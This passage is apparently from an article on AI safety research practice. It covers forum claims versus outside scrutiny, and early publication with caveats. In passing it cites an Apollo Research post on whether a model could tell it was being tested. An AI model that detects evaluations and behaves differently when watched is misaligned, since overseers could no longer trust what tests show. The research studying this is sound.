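Outside checks take time that researchers often say they don't have. The doctoral student proposed that researchers follow up any claim on the forums that would matter if true, but that governments and funders wait until someone has defended the claim before qualified outsiders. The student accepted that this would have made governments slow to notice AI risk, but it would not have stopped anyone from studying the risk.

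Researchers can also publish right away and say that the work is unfinished. Apollo Research did this with a post about whether a model could tell it was being tested, describing the post as less rigorous than its papers. Summerfield and colleagues admired the warning but noted that such warnings don't stop others from citing the work as stronger evidence than it is.
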